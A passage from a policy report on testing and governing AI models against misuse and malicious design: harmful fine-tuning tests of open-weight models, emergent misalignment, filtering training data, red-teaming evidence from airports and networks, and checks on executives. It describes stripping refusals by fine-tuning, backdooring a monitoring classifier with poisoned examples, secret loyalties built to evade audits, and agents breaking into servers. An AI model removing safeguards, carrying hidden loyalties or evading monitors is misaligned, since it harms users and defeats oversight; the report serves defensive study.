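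An attacker would start by removing the model's refusals, so the developer learns little from counting how often the finished model refuses dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, than from models that run only on the developer's servers.

### How the test works

The developer gives a small team the weights, a budget and a goal, such as making the model as useful as possible to someone planning a biological attack. It also writes down in advance what result would be too dangerous. The team fine-tunes the model towards the goal, under containment rules at least as strict as those for a red-team exercise, and then gives the same questions to the original model, the altered one and the best models already available. Comparing the altered model with the original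 shows how much an attacker's work adds, and comparing it with the best available models shows roughly how much a release would add to what people can already get.

A test's budget determines which attacker it represents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors who can match the staff of the model's developer. The test should assume a strong attacker even if the model's developer mostly worries about weak ones. Skilled developers far outnumber professional teams, but one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download.

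A company that never publishes its model's weights should run the test too, because if a thief could make the model dangerous, the company has reason to pay for a higher level of security.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI had delayed the release in July for more safety testing, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. The test used the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI's own best training methods.

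The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracked, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level at it.

| Compared with | Altered model in biology | Altered model in cybersecurity |
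|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all open-weight | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No measured baseline |

In four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The extra training barely improved its performance in cybersecurity. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks, mostly because the models managed their time badly, misused their tools and stopped early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level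 hacking puzzles. An attacker searching published code for flaws might accept that, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology was that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either domain. The company released the weights, and Transformer reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared.

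The decision looks reasonable on this evidence, though OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and scores on some tests varied by several points by chance. They also altered only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from rival models. That makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, which is safer than making it look smaller. The comparison with o3 is much less reassuring now than it was then. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

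### Later tests

No later developer has published a harmful fine-tuning test in as much detail. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, the Chinese company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI treat such tests as necessary before an open-weight release. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. The framework gives no scores from those examinations, so outsiders can't judge the results.

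Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, with extra safety training for use without outside guardrails, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. An attacker would try to undo this training, so a useful measure would be how long it lasts when Meta tries to remove it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, but it does so for a version that developers access through Meta's servers.

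British and American government institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 23 July 2026. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive hacking, and that its weights were released a week later anyway. This is a second-hand account, and the safeguards' failure doesn't show how useful the help was.

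RAND has since tested several open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says that the models' abilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that information is one small step towards an attack, since the attacker still has to obtain materials and then make, test and release the agent. A model's high score on a biology test therefore doesn't show that someone using it could produce a weapon, and nobody has a good way to measure the gap between the two.

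Models trained on biological data need this testing too. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to them and assumes that an attacker will fine-tune them.

### A little bad data can go a long way

An attacker may not need training data about the harm he wants to cause. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The resulting model gave harmful advice and praised the enslavement of humans by AI in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the examples showed users asking for insecure code for a security class.

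This makes it easier for an attacker to make a model broadly unpleasant. Six thousand short examples are easy to produce, and none has to mention violence. Betley and colleagues didn't need GPT-4o's weights, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. A company that offers such a service should therefore test the fine-tuned model as well as screen the customer's data.

A model that can competently help someone cause harm is much harder to produce this way. The training changes how a model behaves without teaching it any biology, and the altered GPT-4o refused openly harmful requests more often than a model trained simply to comply. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They tried different training schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less spillover.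 This spillover makes a deliberate flaw harder to hide, since a model meant only to write insecure code for certain customers might also insult the others, which could expose the flaw.

### Removing the dangerous knowledge first

Most attempts to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning add a defence after the main training, and these defences haven't held up well. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that they erode as an attacker keeps training the model, and Tse and colleagues report that leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after very little further training. Buyers should also be wary of claims that one defence beats another, because researchers have no standard way to measure resistance, according to Pandey, Vajpayee and colleagues, who propose one in *TamperBench*.

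The more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

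The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The researchers report that this was more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the defences added after training.

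This is the best result in the field, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good data would be the bottleneck, because the data they used and its tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. The attacker OpenAI imagined could afford both the computing time and the data.

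The researchers list other limits:

- They trained fairly small models that could not hold a normal conversation, and tested them with multiple-choice questions that only approximate dangerous knowledge.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. Adding a second defence helped, but none of their models withstood retraining and supplied information together.
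- Filtering seems to work for precise facts and much less well for tendencies, such as being abusive or willing to help with a crime.

The last limit is the most serious for malicious design, because a model needs no rare facts to deceive customers or favour a politician, which leaves nothing obvious to filter out. Mild filtering may not do much even for biology. OpenAI had screened gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several of its biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found it about as good at biology as a comparable model whose biology data hadn't been cut this way.

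Another idea is to publish most of the weights and protect a small part on which the model's safety depends. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes this but does not consider attackers who remove or replace the protected part, on the grounds that doing so would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That might stop a hobbyist, but it offers little protection against a state.

### Whether to publish weights at all

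Pistono and Yampolskiy thought closed source protected malicious designers, and even called proprietary software unethical. In 2016 they welcomed the founding of OpenAI, then a new non-profit, as a step in the right direction. But they conceded that open code would help less skilled attackers, and they had no solution to that problem.

Their case for openness has become stronger in some ways. A few companies now run the most capable models, and outsiders can't check whether an executive has had one altered. Anyone can examine published weights, and a customer can keep using a version that researchers have already studied. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. After OpenAI's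 agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its investigation as an attack and blocked it.

The case against publication has become stronger too. Published weights are much harder to inspect than published code, and most developers leave out the training data, so publication allows less outside scrutiny than people used to expect from open source. Attackers still get everything they need. Anthropic could ban accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development because it could see what they were doing. Nobody can monitor or ban users this way when a model runs on a stranger's computer. Tse and colleagues take some comfort from the cost of running the largest models, but CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports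 that Meta's model runs on two Apple desktop computers. Retraining it would take far more computing power.

People can cite the lag between open-weight models and the frontier to argue for or against publishing a model's weights. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated the lag at six to twelve months. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it claims K3 beats some of them at rebuilding software projects, and RAND found little difference in the models it tested. If the lag is under a year, refusing to publish one model delays attackers only briefly, and a rival may publish a similar one next month. But those months may be all the time that hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers have to prepare for a new capability, and they lose that time if developers publish the best models immediately.

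Meta's executives have made statements on both sides of the disagreement. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, while Alexandr Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

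Pistono and Yampolskiy's main argument seems most convincing for secret loyalties, where the culprit may run the company, and their concession seems most convincing for crude retraining by outsiders. A developer can address much of the concern about secret loyalties by letting independent auditors examine the weights and data on its own machines. There is no comparable safeguard against retraining once the weights are public. Publishing the weights therefore seems right for most models, but wrong for one that an attacker could modify to give real help with a mass-casualty attack.

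### What result should stop a release

The developer should stop a release if the altered model reaches the danger threshold set before the test, or if the result is too uncertain to rule that out. For example, if the threshold is a score of 50, an altered model that scores 46, give or take 6, fails because its true score could be as high as 52. A model also fails if its score was still rising when the team's budget ran out, because a real attacker would keep modifying it.

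For a model below the line, the developer can decide how to release it by comparing it with existing models. If it adds little beyond them, the developer can publish it. If it adds a lot, the developer can give it to vetted users first and wait before publishing it, as Tse and colleagues recommend for models in the middle of their three risk zones.

Comparing a new model with the best open model shouldn't replace a fixed limit. Suppose the best open model scores 30 and developers allow any release that adds no more than 5 points. Five successive releases that each add 4 points would all pass and raise the score to 50. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual increase.

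Holding back a model will sometimes achieve nothing because an equally dangerous open model already exists. When a developer makes this argument, an independent tester should confirm it by giving both models the same harmful fine-tuning and checking that the open one is as dangerous and as easy to run. Otherwise two developers could each justify a release by citing the other's model.

A strict rule will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm, but that mistake is fairly minor because the developer can still publish the weights six months later. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a downloaded one. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one. They can also wait for better retraining methods and try them in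 2030 on weights that passed a test in 2026.

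## What the evidence says about whether red-teaming reduces harm

A red-team exercise reduces harm only if the testers find real flaws, the company fixes them, and the fixes stop attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Advocates of red-teaming often cite evidence that testers find flaws as if it proved the rest. The grades in this table are judgements, and those in the last column depend heavily on the other two columns.

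| Claim | Airports and computer networks | Safeguards on AI models | Malicious design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teams find flaws | Strong | Strong | Fair for procedures, mixed for tampered models |
| Organisations fix what is found | Mixed, often poor | Mixed and hard to check | Very little public evidence |
| Harm falls as a result | Weak | Weak | Inference from other fields |

### What AI red teams have found

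Red-teamers nearly always find problems. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, gathered public reports of six exercises. Five tested one system each (Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude), and the sixth tested various models at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. All six found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

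The exercises had little else in common. One concerned national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some used chosen experts, others used crowdworkers or people attending the conference, and some used language models as the attackers. Two lasted six or seven months, whereas crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some crowdworkers kept repeating whatever attack was easiest. Only three of the six exercises produced published examples of what went wrong, and none came with a full account of its cost. A company that said it had red-teamed a model could therefore have been describing very different kinds of exercise.

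Research papers on red-teaming had a similar problem. Of the 104 that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with content whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with failures that almost everyone would reject, such as leaking private data or writing insecure code. Most of the papers therefore did not cover insecure code, which is one of the likelier products of malicious design.

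Practice has become more uniform in some places since those findings, but participants at a December 2024 workshop still acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no established best practices (CSET, 2025). Outside testers have since begun to apply one method to several companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models tested under identical conditions. Such results let customers compare models, but they don't standardize the companies' own exercises. They also concern what a user can get out of a finished model, not whether an employee can alter one.

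In cases of malicious design, the evidence that red teams find flaws is strongest for tests that resemble an ordinary break-in. It is weaker for models that have already been tampered with, because auditors who could only prompt such models have often missed the flaw.

### Thirty years of tests at airports

The longest public record of what happens after a red team finds flaws comes from American airports, where testers try to get dummy bombs and weapons past screeners. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team of four to eight people. The team hid dummy bombs among other belongings, as a terrorist might, while ordinary FAA inspectors had to place theirs in uncluttered bags where screeners could easily see them.

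At Frankfurt in 1996, the team planned 60 tests of checked-baggage screening. Screeners missed all of the first 13 bags. The team paused for a few months to let the American airlines improve, then tried another 18, and screeners missed those too. The FAA then ended the exercise.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) found that the FAA's red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, but screening had shown no sustained improvement. The FAA sent airlines letters of correction and imposed some fines. But its headquarters didn't track whether anyone had corrected the faults, and the local offices that supervised airports day to day usually didn't see the letters. The red team heard little about what happened to its findings.

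One member of the team thought this was deliberate. Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, told the commission investigating the September 2001 attacks that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time and that the FAA had suppressed the team's warnings. The inspector general's investigators did not find evidence of a cover-up. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, considered their findings reasonable, but concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and endangered the public. The motive hardly matters to someone setting up a red team, because the flaws stay unfixed whether warnings are neglected or suppressed.

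The tests had some effect. After the Frankfurt tests, FAA staff trained screeners using X-ray images of the bags they had missed, and Germany agreed to add further layers of screening. But nobody can show that better follow-up elsewhere would have prevented the September 2001 hijackings. Much of the red team's work concerned bombs in baggage, while the hijackers apparently relied on small blades, many of which the rules at the time allowed on board.

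The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over airport screening after the September 11 attacks, and testers continued to get past its screeners. In June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News that screeners had failed 67 of 70 recent tests, citing officials briefed on a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The results are classified, so the inspector general, John Roth, could not give Congress a number, but he said that his staff had run tests at eight airports and that the results were troubling and consistent across all of them (*TSA*, 2015).

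Accounts differ on who carried out the 2015 TSA tests. ABC called the testers red teams, and a former head of the TSA had described the agency's red-team testers in 2013 as "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screening rules were. Roth said the 2015 tests were done by auditors with no special knowledge or training. If so, the TSA could not blame the failures on unusually skilled testers. A manager whose reviewers have approved a poisoned file in an exercise will also be tempted to blame the testers' skill, so the record of the exercise should describe exactly what the testers knew and what help they had.

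This time, the homeland security secretary demanded a plan within a day of receiving the preliminary results, and changes to the TSA's leadership, training and operations followed. The inspector general's office tested screening again in 2017, and International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an ABC source's estimate that screeners failed around 80% of the time. If both leaks are accurate, the failure rate fell from about 96% to about 80%. That may be a real improvement, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how many tests the office ran in 2017 and whether the testers used similar methods.

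Repairs to the wider system took much longer. In 2015 the TSA created a formal process for dealing with systemic weaknesses, and its inspectors submitted nine. According to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the process had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018, though the TSA had closed one after two years because the office concerned changed its policy. Three of the others went four to seven months before anyone took charge of them. At a hearing that year, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives complained that 37 of the inspector general's recommendations on aviation security were still open, several of them many years old.

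Roth reported that the TSA had invested more than $550 million in checked-baggage screening after a critical report in 2009, but that tests in 2014 found no improvement.

The TSA has since set a 60-day deadline for naming an owner and agreeing on a plan for each weakness. It also added quarterly reviews and a process for referring late repairs to the agency's head. GAO accepted these changes. They are evidence of a better procedure, and a company could copy them, but they don't show that screeners now catch more bombs.

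The airport record also suggests that departments shouldn't assess their own work. When airport staff tested their colleagues, they recorded higher detection rates than testers from headquarters did on the same tests, and GAO found the gap too large for the data to meet the TSA's own standard for reliability. In 2020 the TSA began using specially trained teams with standardised test items at a sample of airports chosen to represent the country, which is the kind of consistent testing needed to measure a trend.

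Even perfect data on detection would not show that the tests had reduced harm. No bomb has brought down an American airliner since 2001, including in the years when screeners were reportedly missing almost every dummy. Few people try, and intelligence work and luck have stopped some of those who did. With so little harm to count, researchers could not detect an effect of testing on the number of attacks.

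An AI company can't apply these percentages to itself, because a screener looks for known kinds of object in thousands of bags, while a reviewer at a developer may see one malicious change in a career, made by a trusted colleague and designed to look normal. The failure to follow up is much more relevant, since any organisation can fail to get a finding to the people who have to fix the problem. Some of the AI testers Ren and colleagues interviewed described something similar.

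### Break-ins by the US cybersecurity agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) breaks into the networks of American organisations with their leaders' consent, and has published detailed accounts of some of these tests. The tests are a closer parallel to malicious design than airport screening is, because an outside attacker who wants to alter a model also has to get into a network and stay there unnoticed.

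In a case that CISA published in February 2023, a large infrastructure organisation with a mature security programme did not detect the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. In another, published in July 2024, a federal agency failed to notice the team for about five months. After the team told its contacts there about the unpatched server it had used to get in, the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. In a third, from November 2024, the team entered the network through a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a server, which earlier testers had left behind.

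The last case shows that an exercise can add to the danger it was meant to reduce. A red team at an AI company could do the same by forgetting to remove a marked file, a test account or a copy of a tampered model.

CISA measured whether its red team could get into each network, how far it could go and whether anyone noticed. It then gave each organisation recommendations and published the lessons for others. These accounts don't compare later breaches at tested organisations with those at similar untested ones, so they can't show that the tests prevented any. CISA also chooses which cases to publish, and three selected cases can't be used to estimate how often networks fail. The accounts are good evidence that capable defenders miss intruders, but weaker evidence about the risk from an engineer who already has permission to change the data.

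### Measuring an AI model's safeguards and improving them

According to CSET, "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". Companies' announcements tend to obscure this, because saying that a model will be red-teamed for safety sounds like promising that it will be safe. The exercise records what a particular group of testers managed to do under particular conditions, and the result can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

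This is right about the exercise itself, but a measurement can lead to improvement if someone acts on it. Feffer and colleagues had trouble telling whether developers had acted on what the six exercises found. Developers proposed or made changes afterward, but they often gave no details and had no standard way to report whether the changes had worked. None of the exercises led the developer to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team may never recommend withholding a model because of conflicts of interest, while an outside team may recommend it but lack the power to make the developer comply.

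The most encouraging figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute's experts try to get models to answer questions that their developers want them to refuse. They defeated one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a method that was already public. For another system, released six months later, they had to develop a new method and needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much expert effort. A novice would presumably need far longer.

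Red-teaming probably contributed to this. The institute works with developers to find weaknesses, and its list of reasons for the progress includes greater effort to find and quickly fix them. The list also includes new kinds of safety training and extra systems that monitor conversations in real time. A company that takes red-teaming seriously is likely to spend more on these as well, so a comparison of two systems can't separate the effects.

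In a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and how well it resisted attack. The effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter much more. These results are evidence against another explanation, that newer models resist attack simply because they are more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute also found much less progress in open-weight models and in areas other than biological misuse, and it eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested. The hours an expert needs to do this measure difficulty and are at best indirect evidence about harm, because an attacker may give up after three hours or switch to a model that takes ten minutes.

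These figures are only indirectly useful for assessing malicious design. They suggest that repeated testing and repair can make an attack harder within months. But these safeguards restrain users, and an insider who can alter the weights or switch off the monitoring doesn't need to get around them through prompts.

### Experiments on devil's advocates

Psychologists and management researchers have tested a related method, devil's advocacy, under more controlled conditions. A devil's advocate is assigned to attack a plan whether or not he disagrees with it, much as a red team attacks a system. Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis of earlier experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), found that people who received a devil's advocate's criticism generally made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. The results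 were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a complete rival plan.

Unlike the airport and network tests, these experiments had comparison groups. They measured the quality of judgements on set problems, often made by students in an hour or two. None followed an organisation to see whether it changed its plans or suffered fewer disasters.

Later work suggests that giving someone the formal role of critic may not be enough. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. People may discount a colleague's criticism when they can tell it was assigned.

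This research supports having someone criticise the threat model before the company adopts it, preferably someone who actually thinks it is wrong. It is of little use for catching an insider, because a devil's advocate can only criticise a plan they can see, and a malicious designer hides the part that needs criticising.

### When the red team finds nothing

Companies are most likely to misread an exercise when every attack fails. Suppose a red team makes 30 attempts to get an altered file into the training data, and reviewers stop them all. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as high as about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one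 file through.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly three divided by that number. Software can try to get past an automated check 3,000 times overnight, but tests of people have to be small, so they will nearly always leave a wide margin of uncertainty.

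At Frankfurt, screeners caught none of 31 bags. By the same arithmetic, if the tests were independent, the true detection rate could have been as high as 9%, which is still very poor. A small exercise can therefore prove that a defence is bad, but only a very large one can provide good evidence that a defence is excellent.

Real exercises are usually less informative than the table suggests because the attempts aren't independent. If an engineer makes 30 attempts in six batches, and every attempt in a batch succeeds or fails together, the 30 attempts provide only as much evidence as six independent ones. If they all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 39%.

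Real attackers don't choose their routes at random, so an average success rate across routes can understate the risk. If 29 of 30 routes into the training data are closed and one is open, a red team that picks a route at random for each of 30 attempts has a 36% chance of never trying the open one. Its attacks will succeed only 3.3% of the time on average, but an insider who has learned which route is open will succeed every time.

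The team could do better by trying each of the 30 routes once, but only if the threat model lists them all. If no attack succeeds, the report should therefore list the routes the team tried, how many separate attempts it made on each, and which known routes it left out.

### A study that could test the effect

None of the airport, network or AI exercises described here shows what would have happened without the testing. To find out, researchers would have to choose at random who gets an exercise.

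Researchers could recruit about 120 development teams from many companies, each with its own data and reviewers, and randomly assign 60 to have a red-team exercise and three months to make repairs. The other 60 would receive the same money and staff time for security but no exercise until the study ended. Without equal resources, any benefit might come from the extra spending alone.

Six months after the repairs, outside testers would make one attempt against each of the 120 teams. The testers would not know which teams had had an exercise, and the teams would not know when the attempt was coming. Half the attempts should use a route from the original exercise and half a new one, because a team may learn to block one route without getting better at blocking others. The researchers would record whether each attempt succeeded, how long the team took to notice it and whether anyone reported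 it.

If red-team exercises cut the share of successful attempts from 50% to 25%, a trial with about 58 teams in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would need more teams if several worked for the same company, since they would share software and information. It would then be better to randomize whole companies, but there are too few leading AI developers for that. Smaller firms that fine-tune published models could take part instead, though their results might not apply to a company with thousands of staff.

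Even this study would measure simulated attacks, not actual harm. Suppose one team in 1,000 suffered real sabotage each year, and red-teaming halved that rate. To have the same chance of detecting the reduction within a year, researchers would need about 47,000 teams in each group, and that figure assumes every act of sabotage is discovered. Blind retests are probably the closest anyone can get to measuring harm from malicious design.

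There are practical obstacles too. Companies would have to let outsiders attack them and publish the results, at least in anonymised form. A safety team may also feel it is wrong to leave colleagues they know untested for a year. But a company that can't test everyone at once has to leave some of them waiting anyway, and drawing lots is a fair way to choose who is tested first.

Financial regulators are better placed to try this first. European rules already require many firms to undergo such tests at least every three years, so a regulator could randomly assign firms to be tested in either the first or the third year. Before testing the third-year group, it could run the same short blind test on both groups. The regulator would learn whether the earlier exercises had made any difference, and every firm would still get its legally required test.

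## Checks on the organisation's own leaders

A red-team exercise can show whether an engineer could get past the company's rules, but it can't easily test the chief executive, who usually approves the exercise and can ignore the result. A safety team has the same problem if it reports to the chief executive, who can move its leader to another job, cut its access to the logs or make a personal exception to the rules. Each of these steps may look like ordinary management.

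### How each measure would work

The most direct measure is to give executives no special access to the training systems. Few executives need to work with training data or weights, so most don't need a login that lets them. If the company keeps an emergency account that bypasses the approval rules, opening it should require two people from different departments and automatically alert the board's audit committee. The company could also split the key that signs finished models into five shares, require any three to sign, and let executives and their direct reports hold no more than two between them. The chief executive would then need help from someone outside that group. He could still pressure or replace that person, so changing a key holder should require the board's consent.

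Everyone's instructions to AI agents should go through the same approvals. The company should log both the instructions and the changes the agents make.

A board committee of outside directors can choose the auditor, hear from the safety team directly and order an investigation without the chief executive's permission. But the committee depends on whoever appoints the directors, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. Boards can also give in to pressure to keep a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case at the chipmaker Nvidia, where the chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November while the board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence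 agency had targeted him. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. Neither case involved a tampered model, but a committee that suspected tampering would face similar pressure.

Outside auditors need a model's weights and training data to look for hidden behaviour, and the logs to see who ordered a change. An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months, has a better chance of noticing that an executive keeps asking for exceptions.

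Published rules for a model's behaviour give these auditors something to test against. If the rules require equal treatment of politicians, an auditor can swap the politician's name in a thousand questions and report any consistent favouritism as a breach. Without such a rule, the company can reply that it never promised equal treatment. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with a loyalty that a developer writes openly into its rules. A secret loyalty also needs technical detection, because its makers design it to evade that scrutiny.

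Protected reporting works because an executive who orders a harmful AI system usually needs somebody to build it. That person can report the order to someone outside the executive's control without being fired for it. Protected reporting will become less useful as AI agents take over the work, because fewer people will know what happened.

Buyers who compare models from several suppliers should also get their tests and monitoring software from someone other than the developer they are checking, because an executive who can alter a company's main model can probably alter its monitor too. Bowers and colleagues reported in 2026 that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples could put a backdoor in a classifier that screens another model's conversations, while weakening the classifier so little that red-teaming could miss the change.

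### Whether the current rules would expose tampering

The table shows whether each instrument now in force or agreed would reveal covert tampering by the developer's own people. These are judgements based on the instruments' wording, because no known case has tested any of them.

| Instrument | Legally binding? | Tampering by staff | Tampering by leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | No, but tied to a binding law | Possibly | Unlikely |
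| California's SB 53 | Yes | If the company finds it or an employee reports it | Only if an employee reports it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Much as in California | Unlikely |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Fairly likely if it left a trace in the logs | Possibly |
| White House accord | No | Possibly | Only with a truly independent board committee |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | No | Fairly likely with full access | Possibly, with full access |

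The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a signatory can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, commits developers to guard against insiders as well as outsiders, to bring in independent evaluators (with some exceptions), to tell the Commission's AI Office how they intend the model to behave, and not to retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities.

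These commitments could help to catch a rogue engineer. But the chapter directs evaluators mainly to four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. An evaluator looking for these would probably find a secret loyalty that an executive had planted in a model only by luck.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its heaviest duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must explain how the company protects the weights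 of unreleased models against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

Those words clearly cover an engineer who secretly alters the weights. If the chief executive approves the same change, the company can argue that it was authorised. A framework that forbids unrecorded changes by anyone, including executives, would close this gap, but the law leaves the framework's content largely to the company.

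Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", though the law has separate categories for catastrophic harm and for models that deceive their developer. A model that quietly favoured a politician could fall outside all of these categories. A company that hid tampering while claiming to follow its framework would break the ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about compliance. However, someone would first have to discover the tampering, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the ban.

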